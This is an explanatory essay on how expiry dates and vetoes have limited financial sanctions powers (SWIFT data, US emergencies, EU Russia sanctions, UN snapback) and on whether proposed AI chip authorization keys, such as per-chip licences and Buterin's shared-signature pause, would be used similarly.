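Legal limits have narrowed some uses of these powers, but expiry dates have rarely ended them. American presidents renew economic emergencies each year by signing a notice. The EU's sanctions on Russia lapse unless all 27 members agree to renew them, which gave Hungary some influence until the EU ended its ability to veto the freeze on Russia's reserves. The limit on American use of SWIFT data probably has the best record, though outsiders can check only part of it.

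### SWIFT data for terrorism cases only

Since August 2010, the European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010) has allowed the US Treasury to use the records SWIFT stores in Europe only against terrorism and its financing. An analyst who suspects a trader in Dubai of selling Iranian oil in breach of sanctions may not search for the trader's payments without existing evidence that links the trader to terrorism. This restriction matters because the director of OFAC, which enforces the oil sanctions, also gives final approval to the Treasury's requests for SWIFT data.

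Under the agreement, the Treasury sends each request to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. SWIFT hands over the data only after Europol confirms that the request is justified and as narrow as possible. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can block any search of the data by Treasury analysts. The Treasury must delete the data within five years unless a search has extracted it.

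Europol's data-protection supervisors first inspected its checks in November 2010. They examined four requests and found them too abstract to verify, according to EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review*. Europol had approved all four. Alexander Alvaro, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the subject, accused Europol of "rubberstamping", according to EDRi's *SWIFT agreement implementation not respecting data protection safeguards*.

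Later inspections were more favourable. The supervisors reached a positive overall conclusion in 2015 but repeated their concern about a "massive, regular, data transfer", according to the *Sixth Activity Report of the Joint Supervisory Body of Europol* (2017). They had pointed out in a report quoted in Statewatch's *Implementation of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement* that most of the data concerned people who were not suspected of anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) took over the inspections in 2017. EDPS (2019) found that Europol handled the requests well but had never seen the Treasury's yearly analysis of which countries and message types were useful. Europol therefore had to rely on the Treasury's assurance that it needed the data.

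The evidence about the searches is better. Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches from December 2018 to November 2021, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). The overseers questioned 697 and blocked 114 (about one in 260) because the search terms were too broad. The EU's reviewers also examined a random sample of 20 searches and found no violations. That proves little by itself, because even if one search in ten broke the rules, a sample that small would contain no violations about 12% of the time. The overseers' review is more reassuring because it covered every search.

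The reviewers found one breach of the five-year limit. The Treasury had accidentally kept some old data in a copy that its analysts could not search, and it deleted the copy a week after discovering it. European authorities asked for 508 searches in those three years, so they too have reasons to keep the programme running.

A more serious doubt is whether American agencies obtained SWIFT data outside the agreement. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency could reach the data directly. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013), passed by 280 votes to 254, asked the Commission to suspend the agreement. Parliament had no formal power to do so itself, and it complained that no member state had investigated the allegation. The Commission resisted the calls, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament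 calls for suspension of SWIFT-TFTP* (2013). The Treasury later assured the EU's reviewers that no American agency had collected SWIFT data in the EU outside the agreement since it took effect. The terrorism limit seems to have held inside the programme, but the reviews can't show whether American intelligence agencies respected it elsewhere.

The agreement's first term ended in 2015. It now renews automatically each year unless one side gives six months' notice, so neither side has to vote to keep it.

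### Emergencies that outlast the crisis

The powers in IEEPA depend on a national emergency, which ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Little (2025) recounts that Congress set this limit in 1976, after senators discovered that four old emergencies were still in force. The oldest dated from the banking crisis of 1933.

Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a simple majority vote in both houses. The Supreme Court ruled against this kind of "legislative veto" in 1983, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. Congress therefore needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to end an emergency over the president's objection, and the president can continue the emergency just by signing a renewal.

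Presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA by January 2024, and 39 were still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a higher number in force because it includes emergencies under other laws. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which runs to June 2026, shows 24 emergencies in force that were more than ten years old, 22 of which involved IEEPA.

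The oldest emergency dates from November 14, 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, most recently President Trump on November 3, 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies the renewal on the grounds that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that ended the hostage crisis.

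Letting an emergency expire has almost never ended the policy behind it. Of the emergencies declared up to May 2020, the Brennan Center lists only one as having expired without renewal. That emergency protected Russian government property related to uranium from nuclear weapons, and President Obama had already declared a new one to protect the same property. The Iran emergency declared in 1995 lapsed for two months in early 2018 because the renewal came late, but sanctions on Iran continued. Presidents have chosen to end many emergencies, including those on Burma in 2016 and Zimbabwe in 2024.

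Presidents have also used emergencies to get around the expiry dates of other laws. The statute behind American export controls lapsed several times from 1983 onward, and each time the president declared an emergency to keep the controls in force. The Brennan Center lists six such declarations. Congress gave most export controls a permanent legal basis in 2018, so the chip rules that followed have no expiry date. In August 2025, Trump still renewed the latest of the six emergencies, which was declared in 2001.

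The best defence of renewing emergencies so often is that a threat can last for decades. When Trump renewed the 1995 Iran emergency in March 2026, the White House cited the "malign activities" of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, among other dangers. By late November, American forces were blockading the country, according to PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade* (2026). It would be strange to make a government drop its sanctions on a country it is blockading just because the original crisis ended long ago. Also, sanctions are useful in negotiations only if the target expects them to continue until it makes concessions.

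This defence justifies keeping the sanctions, but not letting the president decide alone. Congress can vote on sanctions against a lasting threat, as it did with the Iran sanctions act of 2010. A 2019 bill by Senator Mike Lee would have ended new emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. But it exempted emergencies that relied only on IEEPA, so it would have left most sanctions untouched.

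### Six months and 27 votes

The US president can extend a national emergency by signing a notice, but the EU's sanctions on Russia end if any one of its 27 governments refuses to renew them. The economic sanctions, which include the SWIFT ban, and the asset freezes on people and companies each need renewal every six months, on separate cycles. A government that dislikes the sanctions can therefore ask for something in return for its vote.

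Hungary did this twice in early 2025. In January its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, held up renewal of the economic sanctions until the Commission promised to keep working on Hungary's concerns about energy supplies. In March, Hungary got the EU to remove several people from its sanctions list, including the businessman Viatcheslav Kantor and Russia's sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev. These were small concessions on a list of more than 2,000 names. Letting the sanctions lapse would probably have done Hungary much more harm, because it needed the other governments' goodwill on matters such as EU funding.

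The largest asset at stake was the Russian central bank's reserves. In February 2022 the EU blocked about €210 billion of them, most held at Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities for banks and governments. The block depended on the same six-month renewals, so a single veto could have let Russia reclaim the money. The renewals also made the reserves hard to use as backing for a long loan, since a lender could not be sure the money would still be frozen a year later. In 2024 the Commission wanted to lengthen the renewal period to 36 months to support a $50 billion G7 loan to Ukraine, but Hungary refused.

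On December 12, 2025, the EU got around the veto by adopting Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600, which bans transfers of the reserves back to Russia's central bank and does not need renewing every six months. The regulation is based on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers serious economic difficulties. Decisions under this article need only a qualified majority, usually at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population, so the regulation passed although Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

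The EU argued that returning the money would help Russia prolong a war that was damaging Europe's economy. Orbán called the decision unlawful because foreign policy requires unanimity. His objection has some force, since the EU had treated blocking the money as foreign policy for almost four years. The new ban is formally temporary, but a government that wants to release the money now has to persuade a majority to repeal it. Previously, it only had to withhold its own vote.

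The regulation made the freeze more secure but did not settle how to use the reserves. A week later, EU leaders decided to lend Ukraine €90 billion from joint borrowing, after failing to agree on a loan backed by the reserves. The SWIFT ban and the other economic sanctions still had to be renewed every six months.

### How snapback reversed the veto

A new UN sanctions resolution needs at least nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members. When Iran and its negotiating partners reached their nuclear agreement in 2015, Western governments expected that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the UN sanctions the deal had lifted. The negotiators therefore designed a procedure, known as snapback, in which a veto would restore the sanctions instead of blocking their return.

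Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any country in the nuclear deal could report a serious violation by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Otherwise, they returned automatically. Russia could not veto their return because it required no vote, but Britain, France or the United States could veto the resolution to keep them lifted.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected or declined to support the attempt, mostly because they no longer regarded the United States as a participant, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. The requirement to be a participant therefore limited who could use the procedure.

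Britain, France and Germany were still participants in the Iran nuclear deal when they began the process of restoring UN sanctions on August 28, 2025. Their power to do so would have expired on October 18. They offered to extend that deadline if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides did not agree. On September 19, only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, while nine voted against. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months also got four votes and failed. The sanctions returned on September 27, New York time.

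In this case the expiry date probably encouraged the three governments to use the power, because they would have lost it three weeks later. The restored sanctions have no expiry date, and lifting them again would take a new resolution that any permanent member could veto. Russia and China reject the restoration as unlawful, which weakens enforcement but does not affect the EU's own sanctions. Similarly, the American and Chinese export rules on hold until January 2027 will return unless the two governments extend the pause.

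### Winning in court

Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, won court cases against both the EU and Britain, but neither victory quickly restored its business. The EU froze its assets in July 2010 for allegedly supporting Iran's nuclear programme. In January 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the listing because the Council had given vague reasons and too little evidence. The freeze stayed in place while the Council appealed. The EU's highest court rejected the appeal in February 2016, a month after the EU had removed the bank from its list under the nuclear agreement.

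Other companies won their cases and were then put back on the list. The General Court annulled the listing of Iran's state shipping company, IRISL, in September 2013. The Council changed its criteria and listed IRISL again in November. Court review forced the Council to explain its decisions better, but the Council could often restore a listing by giving new reasons.

The British Treasury ordered the country's financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat in October 2009. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2013 that the order was unlawful, partly because the Treasury had not explained why it singled out Bank Mellat when other Iranian banks posed similar risks. By then Britain had restricted all Iranian banks, so the ruling did not restore Bank Mellat's access to the City of London. The bank then claimed billions of dollars in damages, and the Treasury settled in 2019. The risk of paying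 damages may make officials more careful, but damages come too late to save a bank's relationships with its customers.

American courts have limited what IEEPA covers more than how long its emergencies last. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not let the president impose tariffs. The same day, Trump signed an order ending the affected tariffs. The ruling did not affect the power to freeze assets or block payments, which the law grants explicitly.

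### Why the blocking statute protects so little

The EU also has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to comply with listed American sanctions laws, stops European courts from enforcing American judgments based on them, and lets companies sue for losses. The EU adopted it in 1996, mainly in response to American measures against Cuba, and extended it to the restored Iran sanctions in August 2018. A company that would suffer serious harm from obeying the statute can ask the Commission for an exemption.

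A German bank may have to choose between keeping an Iranian customer and keeping its account in New York. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the blocking statute is €500,000, a tiny fraction of what BNP Paribas paid for breaking American sanctions law. The bank can also describe dropping the customer as an ordinary business decision. SWIFT gave financial stability as its reason for suspending Iranian banks in 2018, and no authority is known to have fined it.

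A case against Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary tested the limits of such explanations. In November 2018 the company cancelled the phone and internet contracts for the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, another Iranian bank, without giving a reason. The Telekom group earned about half its revenue in the United States. In December 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that if the evidence suggests a company acted to comply with American sanctions, the company must prove it had another reason. If it can't, a court can cancel the termination.

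This made the statute easier to enforce, but the judges also left companies a defence. A national court has to consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses, and whether the company had applied for an exemption. The defence is stronger the more a company depends on the American market. Nicolas Guillou, the sanctioned judge at the International Criminal Court, has urged the EU to block the American sanctions on the court as well. Blocking them would give him a legal claim against a European bank that closed his account, but the bank could still cite what it might lose in New York in its defence.

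## What is a chip-authorization key, and how close is one to existing?

No AI chip on sale is known to need anyone's continuing permission to run. Researchers have published several designs for chips that would need it, and according to one 2024 estimate, existing chips could get a basic version of this control within a year through an update. Nvidia already has a weaker tool, which estimates where its chips are but can't switch them off. In November 2026, it announced that some foreign customers will have to use the tool.

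### How a signature can keep a chip running

A digital signature is a number attached to a message that proves who approved it. Only the signer's private key, which stays secret, can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the related public key can check it.

In a toy version of this scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the signer multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. A chip checks the signature by multiplying three 16s together to get 4,096 and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. Anyone can work out the private key when the numbers are this small, so real keys of this type are hundreds of digits long. Website certificates rely on the same principle.

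*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a chip could use such signatures. A regulator signs a small file, called a licence, that names one chip and permits it, say, 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key, then checks that the licence names this chip and is new. It adds the cycles to its allowance and counts down as it works. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, the licence lasts just under a week. The chip then checks for another licence and stops computing until it gets one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version, in which the chip keeps running at reduced capacity.

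The permission has to expire because a chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block an order to stop. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore uses a "deadman's switch", which stops the chip unless approval keeps arriving. The target would be cut off if the key holder did nothing, unlike with EU sanctions on Russia, which end unless governments renew them.

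Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Its owner can request a licence by email and load it by hand.

### Three designs

The designs differ in what the key holder signs, which determines whether the key holder can single anyone out.

| Design | What the key holder signs | Can it cut off one user? | If signing stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for each chip | A permission that names one chip | Yes | Chips stop or slow as their licences run out |
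| Rule on certain uses | A set of limits, normally the same for every chip | Not easily | Chips keep the old rule, fall back to basic uses or stop, depending on the design |
| One signature for all chips | A single published permission | No | Every chip stops |

A rule might bar a chip from helping to train any AI model above a certain size but allow all its other uses. In 2021, Nvidia sold some graphics cards with a simple version of this restriction, designed to run at about half speed if they detected that they were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be easier to build, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

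The third design is all-or-nothing authorization, in which a government could stop anyone's chips only by stopping everyone's, including those of its own companies. The first design would let it stop the chips of one company in Dubai while that company's competitors kept running.

### Buterin's proposal

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed an all-or-nothing design. He was considering what regulation he would support if AI risk was high and superintelligence might be only five years away. His first choice was legal liability for the people who use, supply and develop AI. He would want something more "muscular" only if he became convinced it was needed: the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90% to 99% for one to two years, to give humanity more time to prepare.

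The mechanism would apply to industrial-scale AI hardware, not consumer devices. A trusted chip in each piece of hardware would let it keep running only if it received three signatures every week, all of them required, from major international bodies, at least one of them not affiliated with a military. The signatures would be "device-independent", so authorizing one device would authorize all the others. The hardware could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger, which would make it hard to pass them secretly to a favoured user.

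All three bodies have to sign, so any one of them could stop every equipped machine in about a week by refusing.

Buterin argues that this ability would do developers little harm until someone used it. It also wouldn't require guessing how future AI systems will work, because AI quality has depended heavily on computing power across several generations of the technology. He thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage extending the scheme to laptops and phones. Inspectors could also check the hardware at random.

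Buterin's main argument is that a shared signature, unlike a law ordering data centres to shut down, can't include an exception for the army. Governments normally exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He contrasts the shared signature with export controls, which he says have a "we trust our side, but not the other side" philosophy. He also rejects the proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. If limits are necessary, Buterin wants them to apply to everyone equally.

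He calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today. It would also take years to become effective. The signers can cut only the computing power of machines that contain the mechanism, so a 90% cut requires 90% of the world's computing power to be in such machines. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If the world's total kept growing at that rate and every new AI chip had the mechanism from January 2028, older chips would still provide 10% of the total in October 2030 and 1% in mid-2033. Huawei's new chips would need the mechanism too, so the scheme could not reach its target without China.

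Buterin also leaves open how a chip would check that a signature is new. In Petrie's 2025 design, each chip generates random numbers for the key holder to sign, so an old licence can't be reused. But each chip generates different numbers, so one signature can't authorize them all. An all-or-nothing design therefore needs another way to check that a signature is new, such as a trusted clock.

A "pause button" can be designed to stop a single company as well as the whole world. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global pause that relies partly on offline licensing. A central authority could refuse to renew a license because of the current level of risk, the user's legal status, or the user's failure to follow safety rules.

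### How ready are the designs?

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious of these proposals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, describes them. A sealed enclosure would hold an AI chip and a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. The second processor could enforce rules, and it could prove a claim about the chip's work, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing anything else.

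FlexHEGs could use many kinds of authorization. In one version, a group of states would have to approve changes to the rules, and chips would stop working unless their owners installed an update about every three months. Petrie and colleagues explain that applying the same rules to everyone makes it hard for whoever sets them to target a particular user. But they also describe individual operating licences on the same hardware, and acknowledge that requiring one for general use would be "effectively a remote off-switch". Such a licence could be less drastic if the chip always allowed some basic, safe uses.

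The table gives the authors' own estimates.

| Proposal | When it could be ready | How secure it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing by firmware update (Petrie, 2024) | Within 12 months at best | Open to physical tampering, though this could be costly and hard to repeat on thousands of chips |
| Offline licensing in new hardware (Petrie, 2024) | 2 to 4 years | Better than the firmware version |
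| Thousands of off-switches inside each chip (Petrie, 2025) | Years to design and make, and longer to replace older chips | Strong resistance, even to sophisticated attackers |
| FlexHEGs (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) | Possibly several years | Meant to withstand states, but early versions may be weaker |

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a chip, and manufacturers can update it after a sale. Petrie judged from public documents that the H100 already had the necessary security features, and thought a first working version might take three months. The 2025 off-switch design would require new chips, but the switches would take up little space on them. Each switch takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 switches would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

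Replacing older chips could take much longer than designing new ones. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to all leading AI chips. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the process would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 and hoped to achieve it by adding parts to existing chips or changing their firmware.

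James Petrie wrote or co-wrote all these papers, so the table is closer to one researcher's view than to four independent estimates. None of the figures comes from a chipmaker, and only a chipmaker can change its chips' designs or sign new firmware for them. The 12 months estimated for firmware ended long ago, but that estimate was based on a manufacturer doing the work, so the delay doesn't show that the design fails.

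More recent assessments are cautious. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing in its least advanced category, which still requires research and development. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) says enforcement mechanisms are still largely policy proposals. It also argues that complete shutdown is too drastic, because many threats don't require it and it would interrupt other work on the same machines.

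Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEGs is feasible. They acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse", and propose reducing that risk by requiring several major states to approve each rule. They say hardware that could only verify claims would give states no new coercive power.

### The dispute over kill switches

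In 2025, American plans to track chips made China suspicious of chips it was already buying. On July 31, soon after Washington decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain suspected "backdoors", hidden ways to access or control the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features and reports that Nvidia's remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had any such feature. Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials also warned Nvidia against adding tracking features.

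Nvidia denied the accusation and rejected the idea of adding such controls. It wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025). It argued that such features would give hackers a way in, and that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor.

The objection to secrecy doesn't apply to the published proposals, because a law could require a licence check openly, buyers would know about it, and anyone could inspect flexHEG designs. The security objection is harder to answer. A faulty licence check could stop the computers of legitimate users such as hospitals, and whoever stole the key could issue licences to anyone. Petrie lists preventing interference with legitimate use as one of the design's security goals. Nvidia also had a strong commercial reason to object, since Chinese customers would be unlikely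 to want chips that Washington could turn off.

### Location checks

Four months after rejecting kill switches, Nvidia introduced software that can estimate where its chips are. Data centres could choose whether to use it, according to *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* in Tom's Hardware. Nvidia confirmed at the time that the software had no kill switch, as Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*.

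The tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses data from the servers and the time signals take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Travel time limits how far away a chip can be, because signals in optical fibre move at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a computer in Singapore gets a chip's reply within two milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can also delay the reply from a nearby chip. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location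 Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and that its records can be used in Commerce Department audits. Customers who want export approval may have little choice but to use the tool, even where it is optional. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt it if that helped get approval (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

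Fleet Intelligence creates a panopticon effect but no chokepoint effect inside the chip. If it shows that a server has moved from Malaysia to China, the server keeps working. American officials can investigate and Nvidia can refuse further sales, but they could do those things before Fleet Intelligence existed. For a location check to act as an off-switch, a manufacturer would have to make chips that stop working unless their location is verified as allowed. Petrie and colleagues list this as another possible use of flexHEGs.

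### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would make chip tracking a legal requirement. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. As drafted, the bill would allow several ways to verify a chip's location, including inspections, company statements and signals from the chip itself.

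The bill's provision on kill switches states only that the act may not be construed as requiring them. A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, cites this provision but describes the bill as explicitly forbidding kill switches.

By December 2026 the bill was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that this bill and two others needed to join the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the package.

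The other two bills would restrict sales without changing how chips work. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. Negotiators softened its ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so companies such as ASML could service them with American permission.

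The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

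Foster's account is second-hand and helps his own bill, but other evidence supports what he said. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, and Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement less than three weeks after Foster's interview. None of this shows that Nvidia could safely add an off-switch, and Foster did not claim that Nvidia had discussed one.

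In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop them from booting without a proper export licence, but the Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. Newsroom America reports that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. The bill would amount to a form of offline licensing if those licences expired, because a chip could then be stopped by refusing to renew its licence. Permanent licences would require only a one-time check and would not give anyone that power.

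## Would chip-authorization keys follow the same path?

Licences for individual chips would probably follow the same path, because a government that held the key could stop one company's chips as easily as a New York bank can freeze one payment. All-or-nothing authorization would be much harder to aim at a single target. But any one of its signers could threaten to stop everyone's chips, and later changes to the chips or the law could make it selective. No government is known to have used either design, so these are predictions based on how the designs work and what governments have done with payments and chips. Most published warnings concern chips that someone could switch off one at a time.

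### The two designs compared

The table applies the five factors from the comparison of ICANN, SWIFT and other operators. The entries are inferences from the published designs.

| Factor | Licence for each chip | One signature for all chips |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority over the key holder | Complete, if a national regulator holds the key | Depends on where the signers are based and what they rely on |
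| Can the key holder exclude one user? | Yes, down to a single chip | No |
| Cost of a cutoff to whoever orders it | One customer's business | All its own equipped chips stop too |
| Substitutes for the target | Older chips, Chinese chips, computing rented from others | Older or Chinese chips, which everyone would want at once |
| Agreement among governing states | Unnecessary if one government issues the licences | Necessary to keep chips running, but not to stop them |

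The clearest difference between the operators that refused and those that cut users off was legal authority. If a national regulator issued the licences, it would carry out its government's policy, and there would be no separate operator to persuade. SWIFT's managers could at least argue that a messaging company should stay neutral, and they delayed both the surveillance and the exclusions.

Joint control normally stops any one state from acting alone. But if chips need three signatures to keep running, a single state can shut them down by refusing to sign, and no state can restart them by itself.

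### Why licences for each chip would probably become sanctions

A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* applies Farrell and Newman's theory to chips that a government could track and disable. It cites estimates that Nvidia has 70% to 95% of the market for AI chip design. If Nvidia added a licence check, data centres around the world would get it as they bought new chips. Vipra writes in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that the United States could impose such a check alone. It could make the check a condition of export and use the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made abroad.

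The same concentration appeals to people who want to slow AI down for safety. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls the industry's dependence on a very specific supply chain "a significant source of leverage." But a government that can use this leverage to stop a dangerous training run can also use it in a trade dispute.

American politicians already talk about withholding chips. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on Senator Banks' website, described three chip bills as priorities for lawmakers who want to "starve China of AI chips". The chair of the House committee on China praised one of the bills, the Chip Security Act, for "denying our adversaries access to computing power", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. Europeans worry that they could become targets too. Farrell mentions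 a thought experiment by European researchers in which the Pentagon treats losing control of ASML's machines as a threat comparable to nuclear proliferation, and Washington tries to impose joint control of the company.

Licences would make exclusion much easier. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia owns 5,000 AI chips, and American officials suspect it of serving a banned customer. Under existing export controls, they can block its next purchase, but the chips it already owns keep running. If those chips needed a new licence each week, officials could shut them down within a week by not signing the next one, without having to find the chips or get Malaysia's help. The company would be in the same position as Nayara, which had paid for software that Microsoft could still suspend.

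Unlike SWIFT, individual licences would be selective from the start. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes them partly to stop dangerous AI training and partly to help solve "urgent security and trade problems".

Licences could plausibly make export controls less coercive. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that today's controls are broad partly because officials can only regulate who gets a chip, not what the buyer does with it. If they could stop a specific dangerous use, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries. The paper also warns that remote enforcement could lead to abuse of power, and proposes limiting such enforcement to a narrow set of cases, such as those where speed matters most. American chip controls have mostly grown since 2020, though, so officials seem more likely to add licences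 to the existing bans than to replace the bans with them.

A second defence is that governments already have extensive surveillance powers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* acknowledges that centralised control of chips could invite government misuse, but says it is unclear how much this would add to existing digital surveillance. That is a fair point about the panopticon effect, but it doesn't address the chokepoint effect, because ordinary surveillance can't stop a chip in another country from working.

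The best safeguard for individual licences is to have several issuers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG report on chips with tamper-proof, programmable controls, suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. A company would then be cut off only if all of those states refused it. If China were one of them, Washington could not use the licences against a Chinese company that Beijing wanted to protect. But the licences would then be nearly useless for enforcing American export controls, so a government that wanted them for that purpose would have little reason to accept multiple issuers.

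### What a shared signature prevents

Germany and Italy accepted the first SWIFT ban on Russia because it spared the banks that handled most energy payments. If the only choice had been to shut SWIFT down for everyone or leave it alone, the EU would almost certainly have left it alone. All-or-nothing chip authorization gives every signer the same choice, because a government could not stop a rival's data centres without stopping its own. Buterin prefers this design to rules with exemptions for the military for that reason.

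A shared signature also reveals nothing about the people who use it. To issue individual licences, a regulator needs to know which chips exist and usually who has them, so licensing creates a panopticon even if the regulator never refuses anyone. A signature published for every chip requires no application and no customer list. (Inspectors would still need some information to check that chips contain the mechanism.)

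These are strong reasons to expect that the United States would not use a shared signature as it has used dollar clearing. American companies own a large part of the world's AI computing, so the country would be one of the biggest losers from a shutdown. But existing export controls would remain, so Washington could keep deciding who gets new chips, whatever signature those chips needed afterwards.

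### One signer can threaten everyone

The cost of a shutdown deters a state from causing one only in proportion to the computing that state would lose. Suppose a week without AI chips costs each country $100 million for every 1% of the world's AI computing that it has. A country with 2% would lose $200 million, and a country with 60% would lose $6 billion. If the smaller country controlled one of three required signatures, it could threaten to withhold it for a week. The larger country would be better off accepting any demand that cost it less than $6 billion, so the smaller one might never have to carry out the threat.

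Buterin's signers would be international bodies, not states. But each would be headquartered in a country whose government could give it orders, much as SWIFT's location in Brussels determined whose sanctions it had to follow.

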